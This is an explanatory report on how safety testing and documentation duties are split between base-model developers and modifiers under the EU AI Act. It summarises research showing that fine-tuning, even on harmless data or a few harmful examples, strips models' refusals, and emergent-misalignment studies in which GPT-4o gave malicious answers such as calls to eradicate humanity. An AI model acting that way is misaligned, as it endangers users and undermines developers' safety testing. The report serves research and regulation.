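# Sharing safety testing and documentation duties between developers of base AI models and those who modify them

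## The parties, the kinds of modification and the idea of shared compliance

A base model, or foundation model, is a general-purpose AI model trained on broad data. One organisation trains it, and others adapt it to tasks such as answering patients' questions, drafting contracts or handling insurance applications. Those changes make it harder to say who should test the model for safety and document it. The original developer does not know every later change, and those who modify the model often cannot see how the original was built, so neither can test and document the result alone. Researchers and industry bodies have proposed several ways of dividing the work. In the European Union, the division has legal consequences because the AI Act of 2024 puts its main duties for a model on whoever counts as the model's "provider".

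*The regulation of fine-tuning*, a legal analysis by Hacker and Holweg, professors of law and operations management respectively, describes a hypothetical insurer that takes another company's base model and trains it further on its own historical records. The insurer uses the resulting chatbot to assess whether applicants qualify for car insurance. If the insurer's past decisions treated some groups of customers unfairly, the chatbot may treat new applicants from those groups unfairly too. Who should have tested the chatbot for discrimination? The company that trained the base model never saw the insurer's records and may not know that the chatbot exists. The insurer can test the chatbot, but a bad result would not show whether the bias came from the records or the base model.

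### The parties and their access to the model

The base developer is the organisation that trained the base model and released it or sells access to it, such as Meta for Llama or OpenAI for GPT. The modifier is an organisation or person that changes a base model made by someone else. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) calls this party the "downstream developer" and includes individuals, academics, start-ups, multinationals and some malicious actors in the group. A model host, such as Hugging Face or GitHub, makes models available to others. The deployer uses the finished model in its professional work.

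One organisation can fill several of these roles. The insurer in the example is both modifier and deployer. If it had bought the finished chatbot from a software firm, that firm would be the modifier. OpenAI trains models and also runs a store for assistants that other people built on them.

Who holds a model's weights largely determines what each party can see, change and test. Weights are the numbers in a neural network that training adjusts, and they determine how the model turns an input into an output. When a base developer sells access through an API (application programming interface), the weights stay on its servers, and the customer sends in text and gets text back. Some base developers also offer fine-tuning (further training of an existing model, usually on a much smaller dataset) through the API. The customer uploads examples, the developer runs the training, and the customer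 never holds the new weights.

A base developer that publishes open weights lets anyone download the files, run them on their own hardware and alter them, but often releases little else. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which grew out of a workshop with GitHub in April 2024, ranks OLMo and Pythia as more open than Meta's Llama 3 because their makers released more components and set fewer restrictions on use. A modifier can therefore have all of a model's weights without knowing what data it was trained on.

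| Party | Can see | Can change | Can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base developer | Its own training data and methods; customers' use, where the model runs on its servers | The base model, its safeguards and the terms of access | The base model before release, including how it behaves after trial fine-tuning |
| Modifier | Its own data and changes; often little of how the base model came about | With open weights, any part of the model; through an API, only what the base developer permits | The modified model in its intended use; the original too, if it still has access |
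| Model host | Uploaded files and their documentation; actual use only where it runs the model itself | Which models it lists, and its rules for uploaders | Whether the documentation is complete; the files themselves, given the resources |
| Deployer | How users behave and what they complain about | Prompts, filters and the setting of use | Outputs in its own setting |

API access gives the base developer the most control after release, since it can monitor customers and cut them off. A developer that releases open weights gives up that control. Partnership on AI notes that it effectively cannot shut down systems that others have built on published weights. Similarly, a host can monitor how people use a model it runs on its own machines, but not a copy that someone has downloaded. A host's sanctions also depend on user accounts, so they reach uploaders more easily than downloaders.

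Williams and colleagues suggest that a modifier with access to the model's weights may be better equipped to find and reduce the risks of its own changes than one that fine-tuned through an API. Either kind of modifier may weaken a safeguard without noticing, because it knows only part of how the base developer built the model. The base developer is unlikely to predict every modification that others will make.

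Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies, academics and civil-society groups, has tried to match tasks to these positions. In an expanded checklist for open models, its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023) names the base developer as the primary actor for safety evaluations before release, with modifiers and application developers in support. It gives modifiers and application developers the main responsibility for safety measures specific to a use, including continuing evaluation and the removal of bias. Under that division, the insurer should have tested its chatbot for discrimination. But the guidance is voluntary, and the insurer would still have needed information from upstream to trace the cause.

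### Kinds of modification

"Modification" can mean anything from writing a sentence of instructions to training a new model. Hacker and Holweg rank the common techniques by how far each customises the model.

The lightest modification leaves the base model unchanged and alters only the prompt, the text given to the model. A system prompt is a standing instruction that precedes every user's message; the insurer might write one telling the chatbot to ask for an applicant's driving record. The next step is to change the model's settings, the best known of which is temperature. A language model gives each candidate for the next word a score *z*, and the software picks among them with probabilities proportional to exp(*z*/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. At a low *T*, the software almost always picks the highest-scoring word. Raising *T* gives unlikely words more of a chance and makes the output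 more varied.

Retrieval-augmented generation connects the model to a store of documents. The software searches the store for passages relevant to a question, adds them to the prompt and has the model answer from them. An insurer could supply its current policy terms this way without training the model further. The quality of the answers then depends on the documents in the store. In another of Hacker and Holweg's scenarios, a maintenance assistant endangers workers by retrieving outdated documentation for industrial machinery. Custom assistants, such as those made with OpenAI's Custom GPT builder, combine retrieval with elaborate prompts in a ready-made tool.

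Unlike these techniques, fine-tuning changes the model's weights. In supervised fine-tuning, the modifier supplies example inputs with the desired outputs, and training adjusts the weights until the model's outputs are closer to the examples. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank alternative outputs, and training adjusts the weights to favour the kind of output they prefer. A variant uses rankings from another AI model instead. Williams and colleagues cite research by Davidson and others that put the cost of fine-tuning at typically less than 1% of the cost of the original training.

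Modifiers often freeze the original weights and train only a small addition. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is the most familiar method. It takes a table of weights *W* with *d* rows and *k* columns and adds the product *BA*, where *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns, and *r* is small. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 with *r* at 8, the modifier trains 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. The modifier can publish these numbers as a separate file, called an adapter, which works only when combined with the base model. Documentation of the adapter alone therefore describes only part of what a user will run.

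Hacker and Holweg place distillation among the most extensive kinds of modification. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". The teacher's weights do not change, and the developer may not need access to them, since outputs obtained through an API can be enough. Hacker and Holweg therefore treat the student as a new model.

Their ranking measures how much a model has been customised. They warn that this is a poor guide to danger, because even a little fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour in unexpected ways. The ranking also leaves out some common practices, including quantisation, which stores the weights at lower numerical precision so that the model runs on cheaper hardware, and merging, which combines the weights of two or more models. Williams and colleagues add scaffolding, which is software around a model that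 structures its work, for instance to let it act as an autonomous agent.

### How many modified models there are

No complete count of modified models exists. Hugging Face's *Models* page listed 3,192,960 base and modified models in late October 2026. Constellation Research, an analyst firm, quotes Hugging Face figures from earlier in the year: 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, and 82,506 derivatives of Google's models, nearly 234,000 in total. New Qwen derivatives appeared at roughly 180 to 210 a day over the first seven months of 2026.

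The number of derivatives depends heavily on the definition. According to Diario TI's *Qwen supera 3.000 millones de descargas*, Alibaba claims more than 300,000 Qwen derivatives, whereas Hugging Face in March 2026 counted about 113,000 models that use Qwen as their base and about 200,000 repositories tagged with its name. Public counts also miss models that companies fine-tune through an API or keep in-house, so they would probably not include the insurer's chatbot. Many entries are quantised copies made to save memory, so the number of models with new training is smaller than the number of derivatives.

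Modification also happens in chains. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, shows a family tree in which one IBM model, Granite 3.1, has 146 descendants. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7% of downloads on the platform are of models that have been through two or more successive rounds of modification. Downloads are a rough measure, since automated tools generate many of them, but the figure is large enough to matter for any division of duties. The second modifier in a chain may have had no dealings with the base developer, and depends on the first modifier to explain what changed in between.

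### Where the idea of shared compliance comes from

Legal scholars began to treat this as a supply-chain problem in 2023. Hacker, with Andreas Engel and Marco Mauer, published "Regulating ChatGPT and other large generative AI models" that year, and Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh wrote on accountability in algorithmic supply chains. Early work on regulation still concentrated on base developers. Williams and colleagues reviewed the literature in March 2025. They classed the paper by Hacker, Engel and Mauer as work focused on base developers and described research on regulating modifiers as neglected.

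The term "federated compliance", as used here, comes from an article by Hacker and Holweg that appeared online in December 2025. It is unrelated to federated learning, a way of training one model on data that stays on many separate devices. Hacker and Holweg observe that a modified model's output is a joint product of the base developer's work and the modifier's, and they divide the testing accordingly. The base developer tests the original model in a generic setting with standard benchmarks and publishes the results. The modifier tests its version in the setting where people will use it, with measures suited to that setting. To connect the two sets of results, someone then has to run the same tests on both models and analyse the differences, a step known as comparative testing.

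In the insurer's case, this would mean running the same applications through the base model and the chatbot. If only the chatbot disadvantages a group of customers, Hacker and Holweg conclude that the fault lies in the fine-tuning data. The comparison requires the base developer's cooperation or, failing that, access to an unmodified copy of its model. The article is a legal and managerial proposal, and it reports no trial of the scheme with real companies.

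Federated compliance is one of several possible arrangements. A law or a contract can put the duty to test and document a modified model in four places:

- on the base developer, which would have to anticipate modifications and limit the dangerous ones;
- on the modifier, which would have to test and document what it changed;
- on both jointly, with each covering what it controls and the two sharing results;
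- on neither in advance, which leaves voluntary guidance beforehand and liability for harm afterwards.

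## How modification changes a model's tested behaviour

A base model's safety results do not reliably hold after someone fine-tunes the model. In published experiments, fine-tuning on harmless data made some models much more likely to help with dangerous requests, changed others little and made a few safer. The base model's score alone does not show which will happen.

Many of the experiments measure refusals. Before release, developers usually train a model to decline harmful requests, such as those for help with fraud or weapons. Researchers test this by sending the model a fixed list of harmful requests before and after fine-tuning and comparing how many it fulfils each time. Another AI model normally does the counting, since there can be thousands of answers to read.

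### Refusals after harmless fine-tuning

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) was an early demonstration that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety. The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned through its API, and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, which has open weights. In deliberate attacks, fine-tuning on a very small set of harmful examples removed most of the models' refusals. The researchers also tried public datasets not designed to do harm. Alpaca and Dolly contain everyday instructions with answers, and LLaVA-Instruct teaches a model to discuss images.

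After one pass through the data, each model received 330 harmful instructions covering 11 kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers with the worst grade, 5.

| Base model | Fine-tuning data | Harmfulness rate before | Harmfulness rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
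| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The starting rates for the same model differ slightly because each dataset came with its own system prompt. Refusals of requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than other refusals. Adding 500 examples of proper refusals to the Alpaca data lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 31.8% to 19.7%, still well above the original 5.5%.

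Both models are now old, but later work found the same effect in small open models. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on the Alpaca and Dolly datasets. They trained each combination five times, changing only the random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training. On a list of 440 unsafe requests, harmfulness rose in every combination, but the size of the rise depended partly on the seed. After four passes over Dolly, the Llama model fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the requests. A modifier that tests one fine-tuned copy and then retrains on the same data before release therefore cannot assume the test result still applies.

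To find out why fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, Fraser and colleagues had the Llama model answer the Alpaca and Dolly questions, then trained it on its own answers. Harmfulness rose only slightly. They concluded that new content in the training data weakens refusals more than the fine-tuning process does.

Those mechanics included quantisation to 4 bits per weight, so moderate compression probably explains little of the effect. Harsher compression may have more influence, since Fraser and colleagues cite experiments by Kumar and others (2024) in which 2-bit versions appeared more vulnerable than 4-bit or 8-bit ones. Merging raises a separate problem, because the parent models may have passed different tests. Results from fine-tuning a single model cannot establish how a merged model will behave.

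Three of the same researchers later got a more mixed result. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) argued that earlier researchers had chosen their training settings arbitrarily, and that safety tests should look at the version that does best at the task because a practitioner would pick that one. They fine-tuned four open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters (weights) on five harmless datasets, including school maths and science questions, and tested the resulting models with 1,840 unsafe requests.

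Harmfulness generally rose during the first two passes through the data and then fell. By the last pass, when accuracy on the task was usually highest, only Llama-3.2-1B was more harmful on average than at the start. Both 8-billion-parameter models were back near their original rates, and Qwen3-4B, which had started with a high rate, had become less harmful.

Some of the disagreement between studies comes from the measuring tools. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that models trained on multiple-choice or yes/no questions often answered dangerous requests with a single letter or word. Such answers are useless to anyone planning harm, but Meta's Llama Guard, the classifier that graded them, labelled many of them unsafe. A model that has lost the ability to answer can therefore appear to have become dangerous.

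### Medicine, finance and law

General instruction datasets do not represent a hospital's or an insurer's records well. Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, came closer to real use by testing 14 medical models that other developers had already released, each alongside its general-purpose counterpart. Every model controlled a simulated hospital robot and received 270 harmful instructions, such as giving one patient another's medication. They used GPT-5.4 to judge whether each response violated the American Medical Association's ethical principles.

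The medical versions had violation rates 3.4 percentage points lower on average than their general counterparts, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.451). Seven of the 14 medical versions were safer than their counterparts. Results varied even within Google's MedGemma line, where the 4-billion-parameter version was less safe than its counterpart and the 27-billion-parameter version was safer.

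A null result across 14 pairs does not rule out a moderate effect. Many of the general models were also unsafe to begin with, so medical training could not make them much worse. Much of the medical group descends from Llama, and Llama-family models violated the principles in 80.7% of cases on average. The same medical training might reduce safety more in a model that starts out refusing nearly everything.

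In finance, *FinGuard* (2026) reports a slight improvement in general safety performance after modification. Its developers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to detect breaches of financial regulation in conversations with AI systems, then ran it on eight general safety benchmarks. The F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe messages caught with the share of alarms that were correct, rose from 79.18 to 81.00 for users' questions and from 79.60 to 82.37 for models' answers. These tests measure whether a model recognises unsafe content, not whether it would refuse to produce such content itself.

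*Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026) reports, without giving figures, that a 2024 study by Cheng and others observed weaker safety in models adapted to law, biomedicine and finance. More detailed evidence on legal data comes from research into a different failure, in which the model becomes malicious on subjects unrelated to its training.

### Emergent misalignment

In *Emergent misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned several models, most prominently OpenAI's GPT-4o, on about 6,000 examples of programming requests answered with insecure code. GPT-4o then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, including calls for the eradication of humanity. Models trained on secure code did not give such answers. *Nature* published a later version of the paper in January 2026.

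The rate of such answers depended heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a rate of 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected afterwards because the answers were interesting, and 6% on 48 questions that they had registered in advance.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect and extended it to ordinary advice. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and personal finance, and prepared correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers for each field. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on wrong answers in any of the fields, and subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones. Training on correct answers did not cause misalignment.

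The legal and financial controls in this experiment resemble the training a law firm or insurer might do with sound data, and they suggest that such training carries little risk of this particular failure. Errors that a reviewer would miss are more worrying. But in the main experiments every answer in a "wrong" dataset was wrong, and real records are seldom wrong throughout. With data written by people, Wang and colleagues saw broad misalignment only where the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned. The effect was also reversible, since training on 200 harmless examples fully suppressed it in a model that had been trained on insecure code.

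Replications differ on which models are susceptible. Schreiber and Goldstein tested GPT-4o and 12 open models, comparing versions trained on insecure and secure code. GPT-4o showed the effect. Among the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed it in both training runs, and three others showed it in one. Because those two models each have more than 200 billion parameters, the researchers concluded that larger models are more vulnerable (a correlation of 0.67 between size and severity). Consistent with this, *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports lower alignment after insecure-code training in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Qwen models with 235 and 397 billion parameters.

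Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found no clear relationship with size. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of behaviour, among them deception, discrimination and assistance with dangerous acts. If a model shows a behaviour in a share *r* of its answers before fine-tuning and *r′* afterwards, they define the shift as

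Δ = (*r′* − *r*) / (1 − *r*).

A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means every answer now shows the behaviour. For example, if discrimination rises from 50% to 75% of answers, the shift is 0.5. The average shift across behaviours and datasets ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger model, averaged 0.306.

Ministral also lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of general capability, so some of its bad answers may reflect lost competence. In the Qwen model, the fine-tuning method was applied to only part of the network, which may explain why so little changed. None of the eight models had more than 70 billion parameters, so the study cannot show whether models above 200 billion behave differently.

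Domingues and colleagues also trained control versions on the same prompts with good answers, and those models hardly changed. This agrees with the OpenAI controls but is harder to reconcile with the Alpaca and Dolly results, because half of the eight behaviours concern harmful requests that a model ought to decline. The training data may explain the difference, since the control answers were designed to show good behaviour, while the versions of Alpaca and Dolly in the earlier experiments left out all safety-related questions.

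Across the eight models, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers on Betley's eight questions, but measured discrimination shifted by 0.18. A developer that relied on those questions alone would have missed the change most relevant to the insurer in the earlier example when deciding who can buy car insurance.

Testing the base model may still give some warning. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the unmodified model's internal activations on a test question helped predict how well aligned its answers to that question would be after fine-tuning. If this holds up, a base developer could tell modifiers where problems are most likely, though modifiers would still have to run the test.

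A modifier's ability to prevent misalignment depends partly on what the base developer lets it see. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of the open models during training and found that they usually learned the coding task before they became misaligned. In five of seven cases, stopping early avoided misalignment and kept at least 90% of task performance. When they trained on reckless medical advice instead, all 12 models they tested became misaligned, and stopping early never did both, probably because the training task overlapped with the safety questions.

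A customer who fine-tunes through a closed API often cannot inspect these intermediate copies. Schreiber and Goldstein had to lower the learning rate for GPT-4o so that each training step changed the weights less. The lower rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. They recommend that companies selling fine-tuning through an API give customers access to intermediate copies and tools for monitoring alignment.

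### Gains in capability

Base developers also test whether a model has the skill to do something dangerous, such as finding exploitable flaws in software. A modification can give the model a skill it lacked when tested, even if it still refuses every request it refused before. Williams and colleagues point out that this can happen without bad intent, because an improvement made for a legitimate purpose may also be useful for causing harm. They expect the risk to be greater when the original model is already highly capable or its weights are public.

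In *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved without Expensive Retraining* (2023), Davidson and others tried to measure how much a model improves when developers change it after the main training, such as by fine-tuning it or giving it software tools. Their measure, compute-equivalent gain, is the factor by which training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) would have to increase to have the same effect. If a base model took *C* operations to train and the improved version performs like one trained with *kC*, the gain is *k*.

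Davidson and others found that such changes often improved a model's benchmark score as much as increasing its training compute more than fivefold would have, while using little compute themselves. For a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, a modification using 10²² operations, or 1% as many, could raise the score as much as training with 5 × 10²⁴ would have. The compute used in a modification is therefore a weak guide to how much more capable it makes the model. This is a problem for the European Commission's guideline that a modifier becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of the base model's training compute.

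The estimate dates from 2023 and may not apply to current models. A gain on one benchmark also may not carry over to another task. In the experiments by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, accuracy rose on the task the model was learning, but rose less for larger models. Domingues and colleagues tested general knowledge, maths and the ability to follow instructions. Six of their eight models changed by less than two percentage points on average, and the other two lost about six points. However, their datasets taught bad behaviour, so large gains were unlikely. Neither team set out to measure gains in dangerous skills.

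### How often modified models become worse in use

These experiments show how fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour when researchers choose the model and the dataset. They do not measure what share of the modified models in use are less safe than their base models. Estimating that share would require testing a random sample of those modified models, each alongside its base model.

The available samples of modified models are far from representative. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) identified about 2,700 derivatives of four small base models on Hugging Face but evaluated only 14, from two of the families. Its sample favoured well-documented models and included some that developers had made unsafe on purpose, so an average over it does not describe the typical derivative. Nakao and Takemoto's 14 medical models are more realistic examples, but they were not selected at random either.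 Models that companies fine-tune privately are even harder to sample.

A model that fails a safety test causes harm only if someone makes the dangerous request, the answer is useful, and any filters around the model let it through. None of these experiments links fine-tuning to an injury or a financial loss.

Hacker and Holweg's cases are illustrations. One is based on a real type of incident, in which a language model falsely accuses a law professor of misconduct. They assume, for the sake of argument, that news reports in the fine-tuning data caused the error.

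Few publicly documented cases of harm appear to have been traced to a modification, although this impression is not based on a systematic count. Even a reliable low count would be hard to interpret, because an injured person may not know that the product contained a modified model, and an investigator may not have the original model for comparison.

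## Checking whether the law makes the modifier responsible

Under the EU's AI Act, a company that fine-tunes another company's model seldom becomes the model's provider. The European Commission expects this to happen only when the modification is significant. Its main indicator is whether the modifier used more than a third of the computing power that went into the original model, and ordinary fine-tuning uses a tiny fraction of that amount. The modifier may still have separate duties for the product it builds around the model. California, New York and China use other tests.

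### What the AI Act leaves open

The Act treats models and systems separately. A model is the trained network, while a system is the product people use, such as a chatbot, which combines a model with an interface and other software. Articles 53 to 55 place duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, the Act's category for models that can perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Article 25 concerns high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, and lists when another company takes over the provider's duties.

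Neither set of articles specifies who the provider of a general-purpose model is after someone else modifies it. The Act comes closest in two recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede its binding articles. According to Recital 97, developers can modify or fine-tune models into new ones. Under Recital 109, a provider's duties after a modification should cover only that modification. Neither recital defines how large a change must be to make the modifier a provider.

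Hacker and Holweg consider two readings of the EU AI Act. Under the narrow reading, fine-tuning a model never makes anyone a model provider, because Article 25 mentions only high-risk systems. Under the broad reading, whoever fine-tunes a model can become the provider of the resulting model. They prefer the broad reading, partly because the original developer often does not know about the fine-tuning. They also point out that Recital 109 refers to duties along the value chain, which would make little sense if only the original provider had any. Under the narrow reading, a company could fine-tune a powerful model on hate speech and nobody would have to assess the risks of the result. They accept that both readings remain possible until the Court of Justice of the European Union decides.

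The European Commission adopted a version of the broad reading in July 2025, in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*. The guidelines do not bind companies or courts, but the Commission has committed to basing its enforcement of the Act on them.

### Who made the change, and whether the model is on the market

A modifier first has to check whether the original model is general-purpose. The European Commission presumes that it is if its training took more than 10²³ operations (FLOP) and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Some models that don't meet these criteria still count as general-purpose, and some that meet them do not. For example, a model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10²⁴ operations, so a company that fine-tunes one takes on no general-purpose model duties.

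Responsibility also depends on who made the modification. When a base developer changes its own model, or has a contractor change it, the Commission treats the result as the same model at a later stage. When another company changes the model, that company can become a new provider. Fine-tuning through an API falls between these cases, because the customer chooses the data but the base developer keeps the weights. The Commission would decide such cases individually, and names control of the weights as an important factor. A customer that never receives the new weights can therefore argue that it is not legally the modifier, but the argument may fail.

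A company is a provider only if it places the model on the EU market under its own name or trademark, but it can do that without selling anything. The Commission's examples of placing a model on the market include using it in internal processes that are essential to a service for others or that affect people's rights in the EU. The car insurer in the earlier example would probably still have to check whether it is a provider if it kept its chatbot in-house, since the chatbot helps decide who can buy insurance.

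A company can even become the provider of a model it has not changed. If the base developer first supplies the model outside the EU and clearly excludes its use in the EU, the Commission treats another company that builds it into a product for the EU market as the model's provider. The rule limiting a modifier's duties to its own changes does not clearly cover that company, because it has made no changes. A modifier therefore needs to check the licence for restrictions on use in the EU before looking at compute.

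### The one-third rule

The core test in the guidelines is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale risk from the most capable general-purpose models. The European Commission presumes that a model has the capabilities associated with this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

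Since the significance of a modification is hard to measure, the Commission offers an indicator based on training compute. A modifier is likely to be a provider if its modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

The threshold is relative because processing the same data takes more compute on a larger model. Under a fixed threshold, someone modifying a large model could become responsible while someone modifying a small model with the same data would not. The Commission also reasons that a modification of this size probably involves enough new data to matter for copyright, and that the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen its effect on systemic risk.

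For many language models, the guidelines allow developers to estimate compute as

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*,

where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. The factor of 6 reflects roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four to work out how the weights should change. If the modifier keeps the same network and trains all of it, *P* cancels out, and the test becomes whether the modifier trained on more than a third as many tokens as the base developer did.

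Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²), or 7.2 × 10²³, operations. Suppose a company then fine-tunes the model on 100 million tokens, roughly the length of several hundred novels.

| | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Approximate time on one H100 chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 404,000 hours |
| One third of the original | 5 trillion | 2.4 × 10²³ | 135,000 hours |
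| Threshold if the original compute is unknown | 0.69 trillion | 3.3 × 10²² | 18,700 hours |
| The company's fine-tuning | 100 million | 4.8 × 10¹⁸ | 2.7 hours |

The times use performance figures from one of the Commission's examples, in which a chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second and averages half of that. The company's fine-tuning would have to be 50,000 times larger to reach the threshold, and would then take 1,000 chips more than five days.

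The token count covers everything the model processes during training, so three passes over the same data count three times. LoRA needs less compute than the formula suggests because it skips much of the work of calculating weight changes. Quantisation and simple merging require little or no new training. System prompts and document retrieval require none, so the compute test misses even a harmful change made through them.

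Companies near the threshold may be unsure whether they have crossed it. The Commission accepts estimates of training compute that the company believes are accurate to within 30%. If the estimate of 7.2 × 10²³ were off by up to 30%, the true threshold could be anywhere from 3.5 to 6.5 trillion tokens.

For models without systemic risk, the total includes only compute that directly contributes to updating the weights. For models with systemic risk, it also includes compute used to generate training data that is not publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 sample answers and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. This could matter to a modifier that uses one model to generate large amounts of training data for another.

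The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the criterion, which it describes as primarily forward-looking. Later training is taking up more compute in some models. Hacker and Holweg cite an estimate that training after the initial run may have accounted for 40% of the total compute of OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024. If so, the later training used two thirds as much compute as the initial run. An outside modifier using that much compute would be well over the threshold.

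### When the original compute is unknown

Many base developers do not publish their training compute, so the guidelines set fallback thresholds for a modifier that cannot be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it. If the original model has systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations, about 3.3 × 10²⁴. For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10²³, about 3.3 × 10²².

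These values apply only when the original compute is unknown, but they are easy to misread as the general rule. *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), a summary on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists them directly under the one-third test without explaining this condition.

In the worked example, the fallback lowers the threshold from 5 trillion tokens to about 0.69 trillion. A company that trains the model on 1 trillion tokens therefore exceeds the threshold only if it does not know the original compute, even though the modified model is the same either way. The gap widens as the original model's training compute increases. For a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the level at which systemic risk is presumed, the ordinary threshold is 3 × 10²⁴ operations, 90 times the fallback.

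A base developer's secrecy can therefore make its customers legally responsible for models when they otherwise would not be. The developer can prevent this by disclosing a single number. A modifier can also often avoid the fallback by making its own estimate, since anyone with open weights can count the parameters and many developers publish the number of training tokens. Customers of a closed API often know neither figure, so they are the most exposed to the fallback. However, they also have the best argument that the base developer made the modification.

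Few companies train on anything close to 0.69 trillion tokens, so the gap has little effect on ordinary fine-tuning. It matters more to a firm that continues training a general model on a large body of text, for instance to improve the model's performance in a particular language.

### Repeated changes and chains of modifiers

The guidelines do not specify how to count a series of small modifications. Suppose a company trains the 8-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion new tokens every few months and releases each version. After six rounds, it has used 6 trillion tokens, more than a third of the original 15 trillion. If each round counts as a separate modification, the company never crosses the one-third threshold.

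The text supports either counting each round of training separately or adding the rounds up. The European Commission refers to the compute used for "the modification", which suggests counting them separately. But the test is meant to detect a significant change from the original model, and six rounds of training might change a model as much as one long round. The Commission also treats all of a base developer's work on its own model as one continuous process. Adding up the rounds would apply the same approach to modifiers and stop a company from avoiding its duties by splitting up the work.

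Responsibility is harder to assess when different companies modify a model in turn. Suppose one company modifies a base model using 30% of the original compute, and a second company then modifies the result using another 40%. Together they have used 70%, but the first company is below the one-third threshold. The second company exceeds the threshold if the base model counts as the original. If the version it received counts instead, the second company is below the threshold, because that version took 130% of the base model's compute and 40% is about 31% of that.

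To assess a merged model's systemic risk, the guidelines count the compute used to train all of its parent models. Two models trained with 6 × 10²⁴ operations each are below the threshold for presuming systemic risk, but merging them produces a model with a total of 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is above it. The person who merged them may have used almost no compute, and the guidelines' section on modifiers does not address whether that person becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk.

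### Whether a small modification can be enough

The European Commission's documents leave some doubt about whether modifiers who use a third or less of the original model's compute can become providers. In the guidelines, the one-third threshold is an "indicative criterion" for a significant change, and each case needs its own assessment. The Commission's *General FAQ* is more definite, stating that modifiers become providers in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original compute. *General-purpose AI models*, by the law firm CMS, follows the wording of the guidelines, treating significant change as the core test and compute as a rule of thumb.

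The difference would matter for someone who removes the safeguards from a powerful model. Experiments by Qi and colleagues showed that training on a very small set of harmful examples can remove most of a model's refusals. This training uses almost no compute but might significantly change the systemic risk. The Commission could cite the guidelines to argue that the modifier is a provider, and the modifier could cite the FAQ in response. Neither document is binding, so a court would have to return to the Act, which does not answer the question.

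The case for a high threshold is that it spares many small firms duties they may not be able to meet. In The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, a Commission spokesperson noted that many European businesses modify existing models instead of developing their own, and argued that a small modification should not trigger all the duties. A modifier can also check its compute before training starts, whereas a change in risk may become visible only after testing. Hacker and Holweg would keep the one-third rule but add a review of the harm a modification could cause.

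### The duties of a modifier that becomes a provider

When a modifier crosses the threshold, the European Commission, following Recital 109, limits the technical documentation to the modification rather than the whole model. The modifier's copyright policy and public summary of training content need to cover only the data it used. A modifier based outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU.

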